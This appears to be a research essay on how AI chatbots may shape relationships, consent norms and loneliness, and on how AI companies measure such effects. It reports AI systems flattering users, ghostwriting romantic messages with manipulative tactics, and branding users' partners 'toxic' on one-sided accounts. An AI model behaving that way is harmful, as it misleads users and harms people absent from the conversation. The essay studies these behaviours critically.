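Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his date laughed at his jokes, stayed late, and went quiet when he kissed her. He asks whether she wanted to go further. The chatbot has only his account, and he may have remembered the encouraging parts best. A sycophantic model would tend to tell him that she did, because that is what he hopes. Across millions of conversations, such replies could strengthen the idea that people can infer consent from a date that went well.

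People already rely heavily on context to judge whether a partner is willing. Willis and colleagues gave participants a list of 12 facts about their relationship, such as "We love each other", and asked which had helped them know that their partner was willing. Ten of the facts were each chosen by at least 87.5% of participants. A chatbot that learns a couple has been together for years could easily infer willingness in the same way.

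A model could also correct it by saying that it doesn't know what the woman wanted, that her going quiet was a reason to stop and check, and that he should ask her. Developers can choose this default without settling contested values, just as they can when correcting overstated warning signs. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a review of chatbots for preventing partner and sexual violence, lists teaching people to communicate consent and refusal as one way to stop violence before it starts.

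### Messages the sender didn't write

AI can also write one side of a courtship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a group of conversations in which Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, gave timing instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and estimated the chances of success. It also suggested manipulative tactics and steps toward physical intimacy. Users seemed to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

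Ghostwriting matters for consent because people agree to sex with a particular person. A woman who spends the night with someone after three weeks of thoughtful messages written by Claude may be fully willing, but partly because of qualities that belong to Claude. People have always asked friends to help with love letters, and tidying up a sentence hardly misleads anyone. Scripting weeks of messages is more serious, and manipulation would be wrong even if the sender wrote every word himself. Sharma and colleagues also found users who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

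Drafting help can also make a message more honest. Someone who finds it hard to refuse could ask for a kind way to say "I like you, but I don't want to sleep with you yet". ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) mentions people with dyslexia and couples who don't share a native language. It also quotes Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who suggests asking yourself whether you would be comfortable telling your partner you used AI. This is a good test for messages about sex, because a sender who wants to hide the AI's role may suspect that the recipient would answer differently if they knew.

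There still seems to be a norm against such ghostwriting. ABC News describes experiments by Danielle Hass in which people who had used AI before felt just as guilty about using it for personal messages as those who hadn't. The experiments used imagined situations, so people may feel less guilty in practice.

### The dispute over pornography

Pornography is the closest case researchers have studied for decades. Burnay and colleagues combined 166 studies of sexualised media, a category that runs from scantily dressed characters to hard-core pornography. The table shows some of their results beside those of two earlier analyses they cite, with each correlation (*r*) and the roughly equivalent effect size (*d*).

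| Analysis | Media and outcome | Results combined | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnay and colleagues | Sexualised media and false beliefs about rape | 93 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Burnay and colleagues | Sexualised media and all aggressive attitudes | 180 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2010 analysis | Pornography and attitudes supporting violence against women | 9 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 2016 analysis | Pornography and sexual aggression | 22 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

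The false beliefs in the first row, which researchers call rape myths, include the idea that women enjoy rough treatment. The correlation with these beliefs is about the same size as the one between television viewing and beliefs that match what is on screen. Results vary greatly between studies, and Burnay and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.32.

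Burnay and colleagues found links in experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time, and conclude that sexualised media does harm. By contrast, *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020) found no evidence that non-violent pornography was associated with sexual aggression, and only a weak correlation for violent pornography. Better-designed studies tended to find less evidence of a link. The paper couldn't determine whether violent pornography makes people more aggressive or whether aggressive people seek it out.

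The 2020 analysis also found that sexual aggression tended to be lower where pornography was more available. This is weak evidence that pornography prevents violence, because those populations may differ in many other ways. But findings from studies that followed people over time are harder to dismiss. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* notes that even an analysis that linked pornography to aggression found a weaker link in such studies.

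Some evidence on attitudes points the other way. *From Pornography Consumption to Sexually Violent Practices* cites studies in which pornography use predicted more permissive sexual attitudes later, after researchers controlled for earlier attitudes. But permissiveness is a poor measure of respect for consent, because someone can approve of casual sex and still care a lot about whether their partner wants it.

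Pornography use probably goes with slightly worse attitudes on average, but researchers have not settled how much of the difference it causes. Research on AI companions will face the same problem. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey in which people with more hostile attitudes toward women were more interested in a sexual relationship with a robot. They may also be more interested in AI partners.

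### What surveys of AI users have found

The closest survey, by Rebecca Ortiz of Syracuse University and colleagues, covered 1,500 people aged 18 to 21, about 360 of whom had used AI for romantic companionship (Dwyer, 2026, *Researcher Examines Use of AI in Young Adults' Romantic Lives*). Some had used it to practise flirting or work out how to cheer up a partner. The researchers also found that some apps became sexually aggressive almost as soon as a user showed interest. For some users, AI romance was associated with less healthy romantic beliefs and behaviour, but Ortiz says it didn't necessarily cause them.

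The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 15% of young adults in relationships regularly used chatbots that simulate a committed romantic partner. It also linked this use to poorer communication with real partners, though either could lead to the other.

No study seems to have measured whether AI changes what people count as consent, let alone whether it has changed consent norms across a population.

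### How a study could measure a change

Researchers could recruit adults who already use a companion app and randomly assign half of them to a new version whose character sometimes declines sex and accepts the user's refusals without sulking. The other half would keep the ordinary version, so nobody would get a companion designed to be worse than the one they had. A third group that stopped using companions during the study would show whether either version was better than none.

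The researchers would ask participants after three months and again after a year whether silence counts as consent. They would also ask about norms, meaning what participants think other people do and would disapprove of. The questions should separate willingness from explicit agreement, two definitions of consent that *Sexual Consent Norms in a Sexually Diverse Sample* distinguishes, because someone might come to ask aloud less often but pay just as much attention to whether their partner is enjoying themselves. The study would need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2 between them, or about 1,600 in each for a *d* of 0.1.

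The study should question partners too, because Willis and colleagues suspect that campaigns for explicit consent may lead people to exaggerate how directly they communicate. A partner could say separately whether anyone had asked and whether they had wanted sex. The researchers would have to screen out violent relationships, where an honest answer could be dangerous, so the study would miss some of the people with the most at stake.

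Measuring a norm would take a much larger study. A company could stagger the release by region, as happened with the soap operas in Brazil, while researchers surveyed adults in every region, including those who never use AI. *The Cost of Virtual Connection* (Kaufman, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 15.2% of American singles had used AI as a romantic partner. If 15% of adults used the app and their attitudes shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all adults would move by 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 17,000 people in the regions with the app and as many in the regions without it, and more if the regions differed in other ways. A smaller survey might be enough if the change spread to people who don't use the app.

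## Compared with what: the alternatives to talking to an AI

The argument's fifth premise, that AI leaves people worse off than they would be without it, depends on how good the alternatives to AI are.

A chatbot's effect is always relative to what people would have done without it, and Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that research on chatbots keeps overlooking this. His first example is the live chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which compared an approving AI with a disapproving one. Even if the approving AI was more harmful than the disapproving one, it may be no worse than confiding in a loyal friend or brooding alone.

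Tappin says that a loyal friend might flatter people more than a chatbot does, and that Cheng and colleagues' study didn't compare friends with chatbots. Its human baseline came mostly from strangers, who had no friendship to protect.

In the live chat, people's willingness to repair a relationship averaged an estimated 4.4 out of 7 with the approving AI and 4.9 with the disapproving one. Suppose talking to a friend would also have left people at 4.4, and brooding alone for an evening would have left them at 4.1. The approving AI would then look harmful compared with the disapproving AI, neutral compared with the friend, and helpful compared with brooding alone.

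Medical researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment. Tappin describes a trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may make people feel worse. The trial therefore couldn't show that Therabot was as good as a human therapist, although some of the publicity suggested it was.

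### What people do instead

Most people seem to have someone to talk to. Simon Fraser University reports on a study in which people described a time they had hurt a friend, and 83.1% had discussed it with someone else, usually another friend, a relative or a partner. *Confiding About Problems in Marriage and Long‐Term Committed Relationships*, a survey of 1,000 American adults, found that 73% had been a confidant to someone with a problem in a marriage or long-term relationship.

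People who confide in others often have better relationships. UT Austin's *Couples Weather Bickering With a Little Help from Their Friends* describes research in which having good friends and relatives to turn to eased the stress of everyday conflict between spouses. But human confidants can also harm relationships. Julien and colleagues found in 1994 that wives felt more negative about their husbands when friends criticised the husbands or the marriage. *The Influence of Family and Friend Confidants on Marital Quality*, a study of older couples, found that confidants were mostly good for marriages, but that husbands became less happy with their marriages over time if their wives had started out closer to confidants in their own families.

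Some people have no good alternative to a chatbot. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice, and its title suggests that one of them saw their situation this way. Participants were asked why they would consider a chatbot "rather than another resource". More researchers should ask this, because a reply that is much worse than a wise sister's advice could still be much better than no advice.

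### What a developer should compare

A company choosing between two versions of its model has a good reply to Tappin's objection. Most of its users will talk to whichever version it releases, so it needs to know which is better for them. Even if both are better than brooding alone, it should release the better one. Tappin allows for this reply by writing that the right comparison depends on the goal.

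But the choice of version can affect how often people turn to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask an AI and their inclination to ask someone close to them. A company that scores only the conversations could miss the harm to users who call the people close to them less often. A company deciding whether to launch a companion app at all also has to compare the app with what people would do without it.

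The law doesn't specify which comparison to use. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly harm people by causing "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines about whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the same AI, or some other source of advice. Courts could reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot depending on which meaning they chose.

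### Loneliness experiments

Experiments on loneliness have compared chatbots with several alternatives. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube or being alone with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale among people who chatted with the AI companion. In a later trial at the University of British Columbia, students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or keeping a diary. The table combines the two experiments.

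| Alternative to the chatbot | Duration | Loneliness with the alternative | How the chatbot looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being alone with one's thoughts | 15 minutes | Rose 4.9 points | Helpful |
| Watching YouTube | 15 minutes | Fell 3.1 points (not statistically significant) | Possibly helpful |
| Chatting with a stranger online | 15 minutes | Fell 7.1 points | Neutral |
| Writing a one-sentence diary entry each day | Two weeks | Much the same as with the chatbot | Neutral |
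| Texting a fellow student each day | Two weeks | Fell, but did not fall with the chatbot | Harmful, if it replaces the student |

De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people for the 15-minute experiment but analysed only 227, mainly because about half failed a comprehension question at the end. Tappin points out that dropping people after they have taken part can bias a comparison, although the researchers got similar results when they didn't exclude people for failing that question. Only 54 people were left in the chatbot group and 46 in the stranger group, too few to establish that talking to a chatbot was as good as talking to a stranger.

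De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion chatbot every day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each conversation. But the relief had apparently worn off by the next day, since the chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their conversations, while the other group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) describes the reductions as "momentary".

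Another of their experiments tested three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant, but it didn't fall with a bot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Making an assistant colder might therefore remove most of this benefit without reducing the effects of flattery, which didn't clearly depend on tone in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

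### A chatbot, a stranger and a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. They published the trial in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology, and UBC describes it in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

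Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam, the chatbot, reduced negative mood more than the diary did, but these daily improvements didn't lead to less loneliness. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, while students expressed less empathy to Sam than to one another. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

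The human pairs had some advantages. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they met briefly in person before they started texting, and that a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite you to a party. Most participants weren't very lonely at the start, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

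The trial is good evidence that universities should pair up new students, but weaker evidence against chatbots, because few lonely students can count on a stranger who has agreed to text them every day. Folk told 404 Media that people who talk to an AI instead of a person are making a trade-off, because "the person would have been a lot more rewarding", which is probably true when they have a person to talk to.

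A trial without a comparison group can't show even the direction of an effect. In the four-week experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), chatbot users became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both results, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

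### Personal advice in the UK

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary advice on a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute. One group talked to GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed suggestions the chatbot gave them.

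People followed advice more often (77.7% against 73.6%) when the chatbot had information about them. They were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Among those who described their problem as very serious, 62% still followed the chatbot's advice.

These figures support the first premise, that conversations influence users, but they don't show how much the advice changed what people did. Someone who was already going to talk to their boss can truthfully say they followed advice to do so. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that they weren't all carrying out existing plans. The figures also rely on people's own reports, and people may have overstated how often they followed the advice because they wanted to seem cooperative.

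Well-being was slightly lower just after a conversation about a personal problem than after one about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues think that the hobby conversations briefly cheered people up, so the early gap may be due more to that lift than to any effect of the advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better or worse than not talking to one. Both kinds of conversation might have helped equally, or neither might have helped. Well-being also doesn't fully measure whether advice was good. Someone who finally has a difficult conversation with their mother may feel no happier three weeks later and still be glad they had it.

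The trial also shows how easily one could blame a chatbot for a decline that would have happened anyway. About 6% to 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, and people who had talked about hobbies did just as badly as those who had received personal advice. Without the hobby group for comparison, one might have concluded that the advice harmed one in fourteen of the people who received it.

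### Two weeks without AI

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to comparing AI use with ordinary life. In it, 625 ChatGPT users went without AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension enforced the ban between May and July 2026, and the researchers checked ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

The published p-value for the drop of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true drop could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The table shows the main differences between the groups over the two weeks.

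| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No clear effect | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

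The gap in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks, although the average difference wasn't significant. In the two-week group, 41.5% reported better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones.

The effect on loneliness was larger among people whose ChatGPT accounts were older, which fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. But the effect didn't depend on how much time people spent using AI each day, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which each hour with a chatbot displaces some time with people.

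In a further survey two weeks after the experiment, which 442 people answered, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported less AI use than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. The records varied so much that a real difference could have gone undetected. People may also have overstated how much their habits had changed.

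This is a careful experiment, but its result is easy to overinterpret because everyone knew which group they were in. People who give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected, and some may have made a special effort to see friends. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by having the comparison group give up AI for a day, but such a short break hardly feels like a change in how one lives, so it may not raise the same expectations.

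The volunteers were also unusual in having agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, which people who depended heavily on it might have refused. Complying for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day, which probably helps explain why 86% of the two-week group finished the study but only 74% of the others did. The researchers adjusted for dropouts, but this can't fully make up for the missing answers.

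The researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. When a study finds a statistically significant effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, the estimate is often larger than the true effect, because a lower estimate wouldn't have been significant.

Most participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and the extension blocked both spreadsheet help and relationship advice, so the experiment can't show which mattered. If the result holds up, help with ordinary tasks may affect people's social lives more than intimate conversations do, because there is much more of it.

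The result doesn't contradict De Freitas and colleagues, because a conversation with a chatbot can make someone less lonely for an evening even though months of relying on one give them fewer reasons to ask other people for anything.

### When everyone has an AI

The alternatives to AI also change as more people use it. Tappin points out that the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. Friends who do answer may have asked the same model what to say, and a forum where people used to get good advice may have lost its regulars.

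A trial on individuals could find that AI helps even if everyone would be better off without it. Suppose that talking to a friend gives 10 points of comfort, talking to an AI gives 6, and talking to nobody gives 0. If friends are free 80% of the time, trying to reach a friend gives 8 points on average, more than the AI does. If widespread AI use means friends are free only 50% of the time, that average falls to 5. A trial at that point would correctly find that AI users are one point better off than non-users, even though they are two points worse off than people were before AI use spread.

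A trial like the experiment by Zhao and colleagues estimates what happens if one person stops using AI while everyone else continues, but the fifth premise concerns what would have happened if hardly anyone had started. If the participants' friends had also given up AI, those friends might have been easier to reach and more eager to talk, and loneliness might have fallen further.

The change could also be for the better. If people took their repeated complaints about a boss to a chatbot, their friends might enjoy their company more and be more willing to listen when something serious happened. An assistant that suggested calling a friend could also make friends easier to find.

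People's preferences may also shift. After five days of conversations in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking any of the human sources. Their comfort with asking friends was 0.62 standard deviations lower, and with asking experts 0.66 lower, though some of that gap may have existed before the experiment. But if people lose the habit of asking friends, a chatbot will become their best option partly because they have used it so much.

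Non-users are also becoming scarcer, which makes it harder to run experiments that introduce people to AI, as Zhao and colleagues note. The remaining non-users may be unusual in other ways, like the people without televisions in Hirsch's analysis, so researchers can't assume that surveying them shows what life was like before chatbots.

### Small benefits add up too

Anyone who counts tiny harms across a hundred million people has to count tiny benefits as well. In the earlier example, raising everyone's distrust by 0.1 standard deviations put 600,000 more people above the threshold. Lowering it by the same amount would move about 490,000 people below it. The benefit is slightly smaller because fewer people are just above the threshold than just below it.

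These benefits would be as hard to see as the harms. If an assistant helped six million couples a day make up ten minutes sooner, they would spend a million fewer hours a day fighting, but hardly any of them would credit the assistant. Nor would the news report on break-up texts that people decided not to send. A company that looked only for harm might therefore remove a default that was doing a great deal of good.

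But benefits to some people don't necessarily make up for harm to others. Suppose that 95 million users become less lonely by 0.02 standard deviations, while 5 million heavy users, who were already one standard deviation lonelier than the rest, become lonelier by 0.2. Average loneliness falls slightly, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the AI had helped.

People count as severely lonely here if their loneliness is more than two standard deviations above the lighter users' original average. If loneliness follows a bell curve in both groups, the AI has reduced the number of severely lonely lighter users by about 100,000 and increased the number of severely lonely heavy users by about 266,000. The average person is less lonely, but about 166,000 more people are severely lonely.

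## What AI companies measure now

AI companies are the only organisations that can see how a model answers all of its users, but few people would want an employee reading about their marriage. For research of this kind, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly have AI models read the conversations and report totals and general descriptions. The results are good evidence of how often a model flatters people and how often users seem to be in trouble, but much weaker evidence of what happens to people's relationships.

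### How Clio turns conversations into counts

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose. The system might receive, for example, a conversation about a sister who cancelled a visit.

1. A model reads the conversation and notes its topic, language and length. It has instructions to leave out anything private, so the topic might become "asks why a relative cancelled a visit".
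2. Software converts each topic description into an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions into groups. It starts with a provisional centre for each group, assigns every description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, such as "Interpret hurtful behaviour by relatives".
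5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes down to thousands of narrow ones, for analysts to explore.

These groups, or clusters, show what people talk about. To find out how Claude responds, analysts have a model, called a classifier, answer the same question about every conversation and count the answers. The question might be whether Claude flattered the user. Most of the percentages below come from classifiers of this kind.

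Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large company could afford to do this daily. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, the final clusters contained no private information, although *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract some.

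Clio has already exposed a harmful pattern across many accounts, which were asking Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

That pattern was easy to spot because the requests were so alike. A slight bias toward distrust, spread over questions about sisters, colleagues and husbands, would not form a cluster of its own. Analysts would have to suspect it and write a classifier to look for it.

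### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for what they call situational disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

This is close to the autonomy standard discussed earlier. Leaving a partner isn't a sign of disempowerment in itself, but leaving because an assistant called him a narcissist after hearing only one side might be.

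A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI |
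| Distorted actions | The user asks for input but keeps control | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Of the three severe types, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Cases rated moderate or severe made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so the low overall rates partly reflect how much people use Claude for programming.

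When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user and rarely by making things up. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which Claude could not know. In one group of severe cases, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users asked for these verdicts repeatedly and seldom questioned them.

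Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message they regretted. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and say so.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when users had acted against their values, since many of those users had said they regretted doing so.

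These ratings matter because developers train models on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected the best replies using a grading model of the kind developers use in training. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the full set. Anthropic had trained this grader to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so such training doesn't reliably correct the problem.

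### A rise nobody can explain

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps longer. In these conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time. The new models may have contributed, but the rate rose over several months rather than all at once. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations. A shift toward personal topics can't explain all of the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

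Even an improvement in the model could produce such a rise. If Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would rate conversations to complain about them, so troubling conversations would make up a larger share of rated conversations.

The classifier also adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

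### A measurement that changed a default

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers more ordinary conversations. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12% of these requests were about relationships, compared with 27% about health and 26% about careers.

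Another classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was higher for spirituality (38%), but more of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships, about a third of the total by these figures.

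In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped people interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because they had asked it to look for signs of interest.

Anthropic found that users argued with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued, compared with 9% where they didn't. The extra arguing explains very little of why Claude was more sycophantic about relationships. If those two sycophancy rates applied to every topic, six percentage points more arguing would raise the overall rate by only about half a point, but the rate for relationships is 16 points higher than for guidance in general. Something else about these conversations must matter more, perhaps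 that the other person isn't there to give their side.

Anthropic then used the findings in training. It identified how people get Claude to give in, such as by criticising its first answer or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and made up relationship problems that used these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's constitution. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics.

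This is the clearest published case of a company measuring a bias across its users and then changing a default because of it. How much the models improved in everyday use is unknown, because Anthropic tested them on real conversations that had gone badly with earlier versions and had each model continue as if it had written the flattering replies itself. Changing course is hard at that point, so the halved rate applies to difficult cases and doesn't show that the 25% fell to 12.5%. Anthropic also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models.

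A lower sycophancy rate isn't always better. The classifier mostly checks for too much agreement, so a model that told everyone they had behaved badly, like the disapproving AI in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, might score very well. The classifier was itself a Claude model, so it may also have missed biases it shared with the models it graded.

### What OpenAI has counted

The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with MIT researchers on it. In the resulting study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. When one of these appeared, narrower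 classifiers checked for details, such as whether the assistant had called the user "honey".

The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. But the two groups' answers differed only slightly in a survey of 4,076 people. Only a minority in either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

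OpenAI and MIT also ran the four-week experiment described earlier. The people who used the chatbot most tended to have the worst outcomes, though they may have already been struggling.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
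|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warns that these estimates could change a lot as its methods improve, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million are too attached to ChatGPT, and that a classifier is right about 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,485 people but also flags 9,985 who are fine, so the raw count is nearly eight times the true number. A company can correct for false alarms if it knows their rate. But if it thinks the rate is 1% when it is 1.1%, its corrected estimate will still be about 1,000 people too high.

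The third row of the table, the most relevant to relationships, covers people who may be attached to ChatGPT at the expense of other people, their obligations or their own well-being. OpenAI estimated that an update to its model had cut undesirable replies to these users by about 80%. The clinicians who helped judge sensitive replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion.

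OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The test it published with the update checks whether a reply breaks the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. A model could pass every time and still be slightly too quick to take the user's side.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives no new estimates. It describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and a planned feature that would notify a contact chosen by the user when the user may need support. Human review is a limited backup because OpenAI's review team is tiny and can't keep up with the disturbing messages, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

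### Findings that OpenAI didn't publish

OpenAI has also studied ordinary advice. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, describes a document that an OpenAI employee gave to The New York Times. According to the document, users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other problems between people. OpenAI's researchers warn that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions instead of resolving them.

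This warning bears more directly on aggregate harm than any of the published estimates do, because it concerns advice to ordinary users as well as people in crisis. It also weakens the excuse of ignorance discussed earlier. If OpenAI's researchers have found that its models' advice tends to inflame quarrels, the company should publish how often this happens and whether newer models do better.

The document also suggests that intimate conversations are more common than the published data implied. Nearly half of 15% is about 7% of conversations, whereas Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection. People's habits may have changed since 2025, but much of the difference could come from definitions. For example, a question about a difficult boss is a problem between people, but a classifier could easily label it as work.

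Anthropic's study found an even lower share, with relationship guidance making up about 0.7% of Claude conversations. It counted only conversations in which people asked what they should do, and Claude's users may have different interests from ChatGPT's. If 7% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships, the average user in mid-2025 would have sent one such message about every four days, instead of every two weeks as estimated earlier.

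OpenAI also publishes regularly updated figures on ChatGPT use by region, age and topic. These could show that more people are asking about their partners, but not whether the answers favour leaving or staying.

### Why severe cases reveal little about ordinary ones

Most published figures are counts of serious cases. A company needs them to protect the people most at risk, but these counts are a poor check on whether its default advice is slightly biased. In the invented example below, a million people ask each version of a model about ambiguous behaviour by a partner.

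| Replies per million conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 760 | 380 |
| Ordinary replies that call the behaviour a warning sign | 200,000 | 210,000 |

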